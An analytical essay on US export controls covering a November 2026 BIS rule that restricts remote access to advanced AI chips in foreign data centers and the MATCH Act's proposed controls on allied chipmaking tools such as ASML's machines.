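Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent the use of an H100 over a network even if it could not legally buy the chip. This was because BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. Export law covers goods, software and technology, and a customer who sends data to a distant computer and gets results back normally receives none of these from the provider. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS similarly considered that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use software on an American server over the internet, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

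### Renting what China could not buy

*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes how Chinese companies leased computing power in Southeast Asia after the United States cut off direct sales in 2022. A Shanghai-based source who had managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators might sign up for large amounts of electricity in advance and reserve half of it for Chinese clients. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor. BIS later added Speedmatrix and Megaspeed to the Entity List.

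A customer can train a model just as well on rented chips as on its own, then download the finished model and keep it. The case for leaving chip rental unrestricted was that the chips stayed outside China, the operator could cut off a customer, and American companies earned money from the hardware.

The 2023 headquarters test did not cover data center tenants. In May 2025 BIS went slightly further, warning that a seller might need a license to ship AI chips to a foreign cloud provider if the seller knew that the provider would train models for a Chinese company and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training models for ordinary commercial use was still allowed.

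In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would broaden the Export Control Reform Act by adding remote access to the activities the government can control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then regulate the rental of remote access to chips, even if the chips were in the United States.

BIS issued its November rule under the existing 2018 act, which it also cited as authority to skip the usual advance notice and public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule therefore controls the movement and use of chips, not computing services as such. It appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because supplying an American data center involves no export, reexport or foreign transfer.

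### Who wrote the rule, and when

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It is odd for an agency to announce that others wrote its regulation. BIS was then under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. It released the rule on 16 November, as President Trump left for Asia to meet President Xi. Reuters noted in The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings, so the timing could reflect either the smuggling reports or the meeting with Xi.

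In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step."

The text uses "super intelligence" throughout in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires the new term. It covers the same advanced AI chips as before, along with computers that contain them and related software and technology. It does not cover standalone high-bandwidth memory.

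### The data center control

A seller needs a license to ship these chips to any foreign data center if it knows, in the EAR's broad sense, that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to a company based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent is based there. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects sellers, foundries and data centers to investigate who owns and controls their customers. It will decide applications case by case, so it will not automatically refuse one because the data center has a Chinese tenant.

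"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center can provide up to 757 of them without a license. For the B300, with a TPP of about 60,000, the limit is 200. Nvidia sells that generation in racks of 72 chips, so three racks, or 216 chips, exceed the limit.

This is a small amount of computing power for training a large model. The 2,048 H800s behind DeepSeek's V3 model have a combined TPP of about 32.4 million, nearly three times the threshold. Running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model. The same chips are enough for a good deal of smaller work, such as adapting an existing model or running one for customers.

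A Chinese company could try to get around the limit by renting 757 chips in each of several places. BIS partly anticipated this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. The company could still rent from ten unconnected operators. Slow links between the sites would make that a poor way to train one model, but they matter much less when each site runs its own copy of a finished model. The control is therefore likely to limit training more than everyday use, although BIS wrote that it was concerned about both.

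The control also applies after delivery. If a data center bought its chips for permitted customers and later gives Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP, the owner, operator or other party making the change needs a license, whether or not it took part in the original sale. In effect, BIS treats a change of tenant like an in-country transfer.

A seller cannot rely on the de minimis rule either. Suppose a Korean company builds a large computer with accelerators made in Arizona, which account for 20% of its value. That is below the usual 25% threshold, but the chips still need a license if the seller knows that the computer is going to a data center with a large Chinese tenant.

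### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each user. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, which both depend on them.

It will be difficult to check whether a tenant's use qualifies for the exception. A chip used to select videos in the afternoon can help train a language model at night, and operators often cannot see what their tenants are running. To rely on the exception, a careful operator would need a contract that limits the tenant's use and a technical way to verify compliance. Many Chinese customers will not want an operator to inspect their work, particularly one that may have to report to the US government.

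### One operator, two tenants

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data center in Johor with 2,000 H100s, all bought legally in 2025. It rents 600 to a Chinese AI developer and 1,400 to a Japanese carmaker. The Chinese tenant's share is 600 × 15,832, or about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. The Japanese tenant's share is about 22.2 million TPP, which does not count because the carmaker's headquarters is in Tokyo.

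In March 2027 the carmaker gives up 200 chips and the Chinese developer wants them. With them, the developer would have 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, so the operator would need a US license before reallocating them. The license would be required even though nothing would leave the building and the change might take an employee a few minutes. Without a license, the operator could offer the developer only 157 of the 200.

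The operator also has to know what the Japanese tenant does with its chips. If the carmaker kept all its chips but let a Chinese partner use 200 of them, those 200 would count toward the threshold too, because the rule covers both direct and indirect access. A second site in Kuala Lumpur with 300 H100s for the Chinese developer would raise the developer's original total to 900 chips, or about 14.2 million TPP, if the sites were linked. If they were truly separate, neither would exceed the limit.

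If the developer had already been renting 800 chips before 19 November 2026, the operator would have to obtain a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to keep providing them. Applying by that date would not be enough. The operator could presumably cut the developer's rental to 757 chips instead.

Finally, the operator might want to buy another 1,000 H100s, all for the carmaker. That purchase needs a license because the data center is in Malaysia, even though no Chinese company is involved.

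### Past deployments

BIS warned that data centers that continue existing services without the required license would "face future export restrictions", which suggests that it intends to withhold new chips from them. BIS could do this without proving that their old contracts were illegal, and it could defend the decision with the argument from market access.

BIS also made several assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls them "significant but contestable" and advises companies to consider objecting before comments close on 19 January 2027. Any claim that operators had always needed a license for such services would have to overcome the opinions of 2009 and 2014, which gave the industry nearly the opposite guidance. BIS would have a better case if a seller knew the work was for the Chinese military, or if the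 supposed tenant controlled the hardware and the rental contract disguised a sale.

Wiley reads the new rule as substantially narrowing the old position but not completely reversing it. A data center can still provide 757 H100s to a Chinese company without a license, and the opinions on ordinary hosted software seem to stand.

### Five more countries

The second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the tenants are. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

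Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the seller files reports, but the data center control still applies to them. The next table shows how the two requirements apply to a new purchase of 1,000 H100s that the operator will rent to a single tenant.

| Operator and site | Tenant | License because of the country | License because of the tenant |
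|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian, in Johor | Japanese | Yes | No |
| Malaysian, in Johor | Chinese | Yes | Yes |
| French, in Johor | Japanese | Yes | No |
| American, in Johor | Japanese | No, but the seller must report | No |
| American, in Johor | Chinese | No, but the seller must report | Yes |
| French, in Marseille | Chinese | No | Yes |

The exemption is based on the assumption that American owners are less likely to divert chips. That is plausible for Microsoft or Amazon, which have staff, assets and government contracts in the United States. But because the exemption depends on the owner's nationality, a large French or Japanese cloud company with an equally good record needs US government permission to equip a data center in Singapore, while its American competitor does not.

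BIS also said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could face Entity List designation or temporary export bans. Import restrictions would have the broadest effect, because they could hurt Malaysian exporters that have nothing to do with data centers.

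BIS did not offer these five governments the kind of exemption it gave its partners in the Russia rules. It listed Malaysia even though the country had its own permit system for American AI chips.

### Fewer options for foundries

The third part of the rule tightens the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025. Under that rule, a foundry or packaging company is presumed to be handling a controlled data center chip, and BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is based. BIS says it wants more oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. The change affects designers in places subject to a license requirement for AI chips, so a small Singaporean company that designs television chips could have trouble as well as a Chinese one. Designers on BIS's approved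 list, such as Nvidia and MediaTek, do not depend on the options that BIS has reduced.

### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It removed the worldwide license requirement, several of the related exceptions, and the control on closed model weights. Without that control, the FDPR for models trained abroad no longer covers anything. BIS restored the older license requirement for the country groups that had needed licenses since 2023 and extended it to five more countries.

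The two surviving parts are the exception that lets companies outside the arms-embargoed countries develop, make and store AI chips as part of the supply chain, and, more importantly, the worldwide scope of the advanced computing FDPR.

The new data center control depends on that scope. The FDPR would otherwise generally not cover a Taiwanese-made chip that a French company rents to ByteDance in Marseille. Because of that scope, BIS can require a license in Marseille as easily as in Johor, and can add more countries without first extending its jurisdiction.

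The legal connection is even more indirect than in a sale, though, because the Chinese company uses the chip over the internet without possessing it. Voetelink's protective principle is a better basis for this control than the origin of the foundry's machines, and the threshold and the recommender exception remove some harmless cases. But the control still depends on where the customer is based, and BIS does not have to show that a particular customer has any military ties.

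### How governments and companies responded

None of the four Southeast Asian governments openly challenged American jurisdiction in its first response. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and discussing its scope with American officials, including how to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. They added that Singapore did not condone companies using their links to it to evade other countries' laws. This statement goes somewhat further than Singapore's usual position that it does not enforce other states' unilateral controls, but it does not commit Singapore to enforcing this one.

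Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared and would examine data centers more closely because it did not want Thailand to become a transshipment hub. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its likely effects (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

Malaysia had the most to lose, since data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit. Four days before BIS released the rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he told operators to comply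 and said the government would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on services to third parties. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had illegally reexported chips and could not simply make accusations.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not accept similar conditions for companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had raised this with Trump in Manila. The condition he described does not appear in BIS's summary of the November rule and may come from wider trade talks. His limits do little to restrain the rule. A Chinese company can still invest in Malaysia, but its supplier will need an American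 license to deliver the chips, whatever the Malaysian government agrees to.

Anwar said Malaysia accepted the American condition because it had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion from China.

Malaysian industry leaders asked for clearer guidance and government support, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data center company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was still interim.

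On 13 November, before BIS had published the rule, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled, according to Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of new controls must explain that first freeze. After publication, a property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that funding was still available, but more selectively, and that projects relying on Chinese customers could struggle to get it. The Shanghai source went further and said that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. Both are individual opinions from the first week, and data centers that mainly serve social media or online shopping may lose much less.

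A data center operator that drops a Chinese tenant because of an American rule, such as a Malaysian company that evicts Alibaba, might face an investigation under China's supply chain regulations of April 2026. If it has to choose, the operator will probably follow the American rule, because it depends on American chips for its next building. The case-by-case policy gives it a reason to apply for a license before it drops the tenant.

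### Compared with the tiers of 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power most countries could import. The November rule imposes no such limit on most of them but provides for closer oversight of the chips after they arrive.

| Who wants the chips | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company, in Poland | No license for 1,699 H100s a year, then licenses under a country allocation | No license |
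| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | Same as Poland | License |
| French company, in Malaysia | With universal status, up to 7% of its computing power | License |
| American company, in Malaysia | With universal status, up to 7% of its computing power | No license, no limit |

All four rows assume that no Chinese company will use more than 12,000,000 TPP.

Poland, India, Israel and Switzerland gain much more than they lose. They no longer face even a formal license requirement, and the only new restriction is that their data centers need US permission to take large Chinese tenants.

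Malaysia and the other four countries are worse off than under the tiers in one important way, because they have no published limits. A Malaysian company depends on BIS's decisions instead, and the Malaysian government has no published way to get the country off the list. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have been in a similar position since 2023, but they had large investments to offer in return.

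American cloud companies gain the most. Oracle no longer faces the 7% limit in Malaysia and can build there without a license, while its local competitors wait for one. Malaysia may get many of the data centers it wanted, but with American owners. It would then have even less say over who can use them, because American companies have to obey the EAR at home as well as abroad.

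## April to December 2026: the MATCH Act and the allies' objections

The November rule controls who may use advanced chips. BIS has relied on the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own toolmakers, which build the machines that make those chips. Members of Congress from both parties want to put a deadline on this arrangement. On 2 April 2026 Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April, with Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, among its sponsors.

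### What the bill requires

The bill would have allied countries that produce important chipmaking tools adopt two kinds of control.

The first is countrywide and would require allies to refuse licenses for listed tools going anywhere in China, Russia, Iran or a few other countries. The original list included every immersion lithography machine, regardless of how precisely it aligns one layer of a chip with the next, and several kinds of etching and coating tools. The Netherlands already requires licenses for ASML's NXT:1970i and newer immersion machines. It can grant them for Chinese factories that make older chips, but the bill would end that discretion.

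The second kind of control depends on the customer. It covers nearly any item that American law can reach if the item is going to a Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, to a Chinese toolmaker, or to any plant of five named companies: SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, and the foundry Hua Hong. Both controls exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own and operate, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an.

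The bill also covers servicing, which it defines broadly to include repairs, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and advice on adjusting a process.

Under the original bill, officials from the Commerce and State Departments would have 60 days to list the tools and factories. By day 150 they would have to certify to Congress that the allies had matched the American controls, or name those that had not. They would then have to issue regulations applying American controls directly to tools from the named countries. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. They could lift the controls for a country that later adopted matching ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened its own.

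BIS could already do most of this without a new law by taking the Netherlands and Japan off its list of exempt countries. The MATCH Act would require it to do so, making it harder for a president who wanted good relations with Beijing or The Hague to keep the exemption.

### How American law would reach an ASML machine

Suppose the deadline has passed, the Netherlands has not matched the American controls, and SMIC orders an immersion machine. ASML assembles it in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, using optics from the German company Zeiss. The Commerce Department could claim authority over the sale in three ways.

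One basis for US jurisdiction is the machine's American parts, which include light sources ASML makes in San Diego and modules it makes in Connecticut. These parts apparently fall below the usual de minimis threshold, but the bill lowers that threshold to zero, so a single controlled American part would bring the machine under US export controls.

The bill also extends American authority to any machine with a chip in its electronics. Like the December 2024 rule, it presumes that the chip was made with American technology or equipment.

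The third way is to control the parts before they leave America. Commerce could forbid the San Diego plant from shipping a light source for any machine bound for China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a version of the bill that a House committee considered in April, explicitly allows this method and directs officials to assess deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers as possible chokepoints. This method has by far the strongest basis in international law, because it regulates an export from American soil and doesn't claim jurisdiction over the Dutch machine.

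ASML could try to remove the American content from its machines. It could buy light sources for immersion machines from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company that already makes them, and could in principle move the Connecticut work to Europe over several years. Both changes would weaken Washington's control over parts. However, Japan would be under the same pressure as the Netherlands, and a Japanese light source might also be a listed component.

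The chips are a much harder problem because, to escape the second route, ASML would need to have every chip in the machine made in a factory without American equipment, and hardly any such factories exist. Even an immersion machine with no American parts would therefore probably still be subject to American law under this bill. Redesigning the machine to remove those parts would make sense only if ASML expected the US government to rely on withholding them.

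Servicing raises a different legal problem. Commerce can easily control a spare part from San Diego, but it has a weaker claim over a Dutch engineer who brings only a laptop and advice. The committee's text suggests using General Prohibition 10, which BIS invoked against Huawei's Ascend chips. But that provision depends on a connected export violation, and ASML sold most of its machines in China legally. Commerce would probably need a new rule to cover those machines, and ASML would have good grounds to contest a reinterpretation of General Prohibition 10.

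### Amendments and the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the rewritten bill 36 to 8 on 22 April (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). In June, Baumgartner offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Original House bill | Original Senate bill | House committee text, April | Proposed addition to House defense bill, June |
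|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| License policy | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Expires after | Five years | No expiry date | Five years | Five years |

If the president signed the law on 20 December 2026, for example, the allies would have until 19 May 2027 under the original bill and until 17 August under the committee's version.

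The committee dropped Huawei and Hua Hong from the list of named companies, although their factories would still be covered if they made advanced chips. Its list of tools that officials must include no longer mentions immersion lithography. The list instead refers to entries on the American control list, including one for less precise machines, and the text removes a condition from that entry, so every immersion machine still seems to be covered.

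A new clause provides that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. It is apparently meant to protect American toolmakers from stricter rules than their competitors face, but an administration that wanted to avoid a confrontation might cite it as a reason for doing nothing.

The sponsors turned to the defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July, the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips went into a package of amendments to the Senate's version, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Democrats then voted against opening debate on the defense bill for unrelated reasons, including its cost and the war with Iran. China condemned the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

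Reiners (2026) argues in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until the Megaspeed scandal broke in November. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add all three bills to the defense package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

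Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). On 8 December the Act was still a bill, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was about to visit Washington to argue against it.

### The sponsors' case

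American toolmakers have to refuse many Chinese orders that foreign competitors are allowed to accept. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill would create "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*.

This is a fair complaint about etching and coating machines, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research. It does not apply to immersion lithography machines, because no American company makes them. If ASML lost its Chinese orders, Japan's Nikon would be the only obvious competitor to gain, unless Japanese companies had to stop selling to China too.

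The case for restricting ASML is about security, because Chinese factories use immersion machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of deep ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are thought to be running in China. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, wants to close what it calls the "allied gap".

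These purchases support the sponsors' view that years of talks have left gaps. Each time the Dutch tightened their controls, Chinese factories bought what remained available. But the talks did lead the Dutch government to block sales of extreme ultraviolet machines to China without an American law requiring it.

The sponsors can also expect too much from the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, as saying that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". A ban on new sales would not stop 300 existing machines from running. The ban on servicing would affect those machines, because they need spare parts and adjustment to stay precise. It would probably hurt Chinese chip production sooner than any other part of the bill.

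However, the deadline gives Chinese factories 150 or 240 days to order machines and store spare parts, as they did before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect in 2023. The bill requires officials to report on measures against stockpiling only if they extend the deadline.

### Sovereignty and consent

The Dutch government objects mainly to who would make the decision. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). After talks in Washington in June, Sjoerdsma argued that export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction. He also said the bill touched the core of the Dutch economy, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

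The European Community made a similar argument about sovereignty in 1982, when the Reagan administration applied its controls to European companies immediately. The MATCH Act first gives allied governments a chance to adopt the same policy under their own laws. The Dutch reply that consent given under a deadline and a threat is not really consent. That argument is partly persuasive, but the Dutch controls of 2023 and 2024 also followed American pressure, and the Dutch government defends those as its own.

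The 150-day deadline is a more practical weakness, because even a government that fully agreed with the United States could miss it. The Dutch took about seven months to put their 2023 controls into force after reaching an understanding with Washington. The 240 days in the committee's text would have been just enough for that.

On 30 November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination on an equal footing and insisted there was "no leakage" from Europe's existing controls.

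That last claim does not address the sponsors' main point, which is that Europe could enforce its rules perfectly and still allow sales to China that Congress wants to stop. The $13 billion of deep ultraviolet machines went to China openly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did allege in June that one of ASML's most advanced machines had also reached China, but ASML denied it.

Germany has its own industry to protect, because Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf are important suppliers to ASML. Zeiss warned that the measures would disproportionately burden European technology companies and could disrupt supply chains. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that France was worried and wanted to discuss the bill, but would wait to see what Congress decided.

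Japan has as much reason to object as Germany, since the bill could affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, but its choice is harder to predict. The bill applies American controls only to tools from countries that fail to match them, so Japan could protect its licensing authority by adopting matching controls early. That would further isolate the Netherlands and remove one of its best arguments, that other suppliers would take ASML's business.

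European critics also see a double standard. The American government has let Nvidia sell the H200 in China in return for a quarter of the revenue, while Congress wants ASML to stop repairing machines already there. The sponsors can answer that the same defense package would ban sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, which makes Congress fairly consistent. But the Dutch also have to deal with an administration that profits from the H200.

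### What ASML could lose

NL Times, citing figures from the Dutch broadcaster NOS, reported that ASML earned about €27 billion in China over the three years before June 2026, or between 26% and 36% of its revenue. China's share fell from nearly a third in 2025 to about a fifth by late 2026.

Estimates usually put ASML's loss from a servicing ban at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. If ASML also lost its machine sales in China, the total could reach $9 billion. That is an upper limit, because ASML could still supply existing foreign-owned factories there and probably sell some older, non-immersion machines. The loss would be very large, but China's lower share of its sales suggests that ASML depends less on the country than it did in 2024. The loss would hurt most if demand from other countries weakened at the same time.

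ASML might also face penalties in China. Under the supply chain regulations of April 2026, Beijing could investigate a toolmaker that broke its service contracts because of an American rule. Beijing could also restrict exports of raw materials to Europe. Reiners thinks China would be willing to punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. Dutch officials recently faced Chinese retaliation in the dispute over Nexperia.

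Reiners also points out that the White House would have some discretion over how strictly to apply the law. Under the committee's version, officials would decide whether an ally's controls had the same practical effect, and they could overcome a presumption of denial in individual cases. Lenient enforcement would save ASML money for a time but give it little certainty, since a later president could enforce the same text strictly.

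### Would limits speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese competitors to build their own tools faster. Moolenaar draws the opposite conclusion because he expects Beijing to use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually drive ASML out of the market, whatever the Dutch do.

Dassen's argument is plausible because a new toolmaker needs customers as well as money. Chinese chipmakers that can buy from ASML have little reason to risk a production line on an untested domestic machine. If ASML leaves, these chipmakers will have to buy Chinese machines and help improve them. Critics of the servicing ban also warn that Chinese engineers would take apart and copy the machines ASML could no longer maintain.

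But Chinese engineers can already study machines their companies own. Like the Huawei rules, the bill would probably speed up an effort already under way, while making advanced chips scarcer in China until that effort succeeds. ASML also has a commercial interest in the argument, though that does not make it wrong.

The most important question is how long Chinese companies would need to make a reliable immersion machine, and neither side has answered it convincingly. A long delay would support the sponsors' case. If Chinese companies need only three years, ASML would lose the Chinese market and face a new competitor before the law's five years are over.

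### What Europe could do in return

The easiest response would be to cooperate less. If the Dutch government stopped sharing information about Chinese customers, the American rules would be harder to enforce. But that would also undermine controls that the Netherlands itself supports, and ASML would still fear American penalties.

The EU could also add the American rules to its blocking statute, but this would do little to help ASML, because the EU cannot compel the San Diego plant to ship a light source.

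The EU's newer Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, fits the dispute better. It lets the EU retaliate when a foreign government uses trade measures to force a policy on the EU or a member state. A law that threatens the Netherlands with American controls unless it adopts matching ones comes close to meeting that definition. The EU could respond with tariffs, limits on American companies' access to public contracts, or export restrictions. The member states would first have to agree by a qualified majority that coercion had taken place, and the process can take many months. Forissier's caution suggests that even governments that back the Dutch might hesitate. The United States could also respond with tariffs of its own.

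ASML is Europe's most powerful means of pressure. Intel, Micron and TSMC's factory in Arizona all depend on its machines, and the United States has no substitute for its extreme ultraviolet machines. If the Netherlands required licenses for machines and spare parts going to the United States and then delayed them, American plans to expand advanced chip production at home would soon be in trouble.

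Using this power would seriously harm the Netherlands, however. ASML sells almost nothing in Europe, so it needs its American, Taiwanese and South Korean customers. The United States could block exports of parts from San Diego, which also contributes to ASML's extreme ultraviolet light sources, and ASML would then struggle to build its best machines for anyone. Its customers would have a new reason to finance a competitor. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defense, and a Dutch cabinet would have to weigh that against one company's sales in China.

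A threat to withhold all of ASML's machines is therefore hard to believe, for much the same reason as an American threat to cut off TSMC. A more credible threat would be limited. For example, the Netherlands could slow deliveries to one new American factory while keeping existing ones running, and offer to restore normal deliveries if Congress dropped the clause that applies American controls automatically.

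It could also offer tighter controls in exchange. The bill's Senate sponsors describe a diplomatic agreement, with "positive incentives" for allies, as the most sustainable solution. The Dutch might agree to restrict servicing at the most advanced Chinese factories but keep selling older immersion machines to other Chinese factories, and ask for a permanent exemption from American licensing. ASML would lose part of its Chinese business under such a deal. The Dutch government would still issue the licenses, but the US would have had a large say in which ones it refused.
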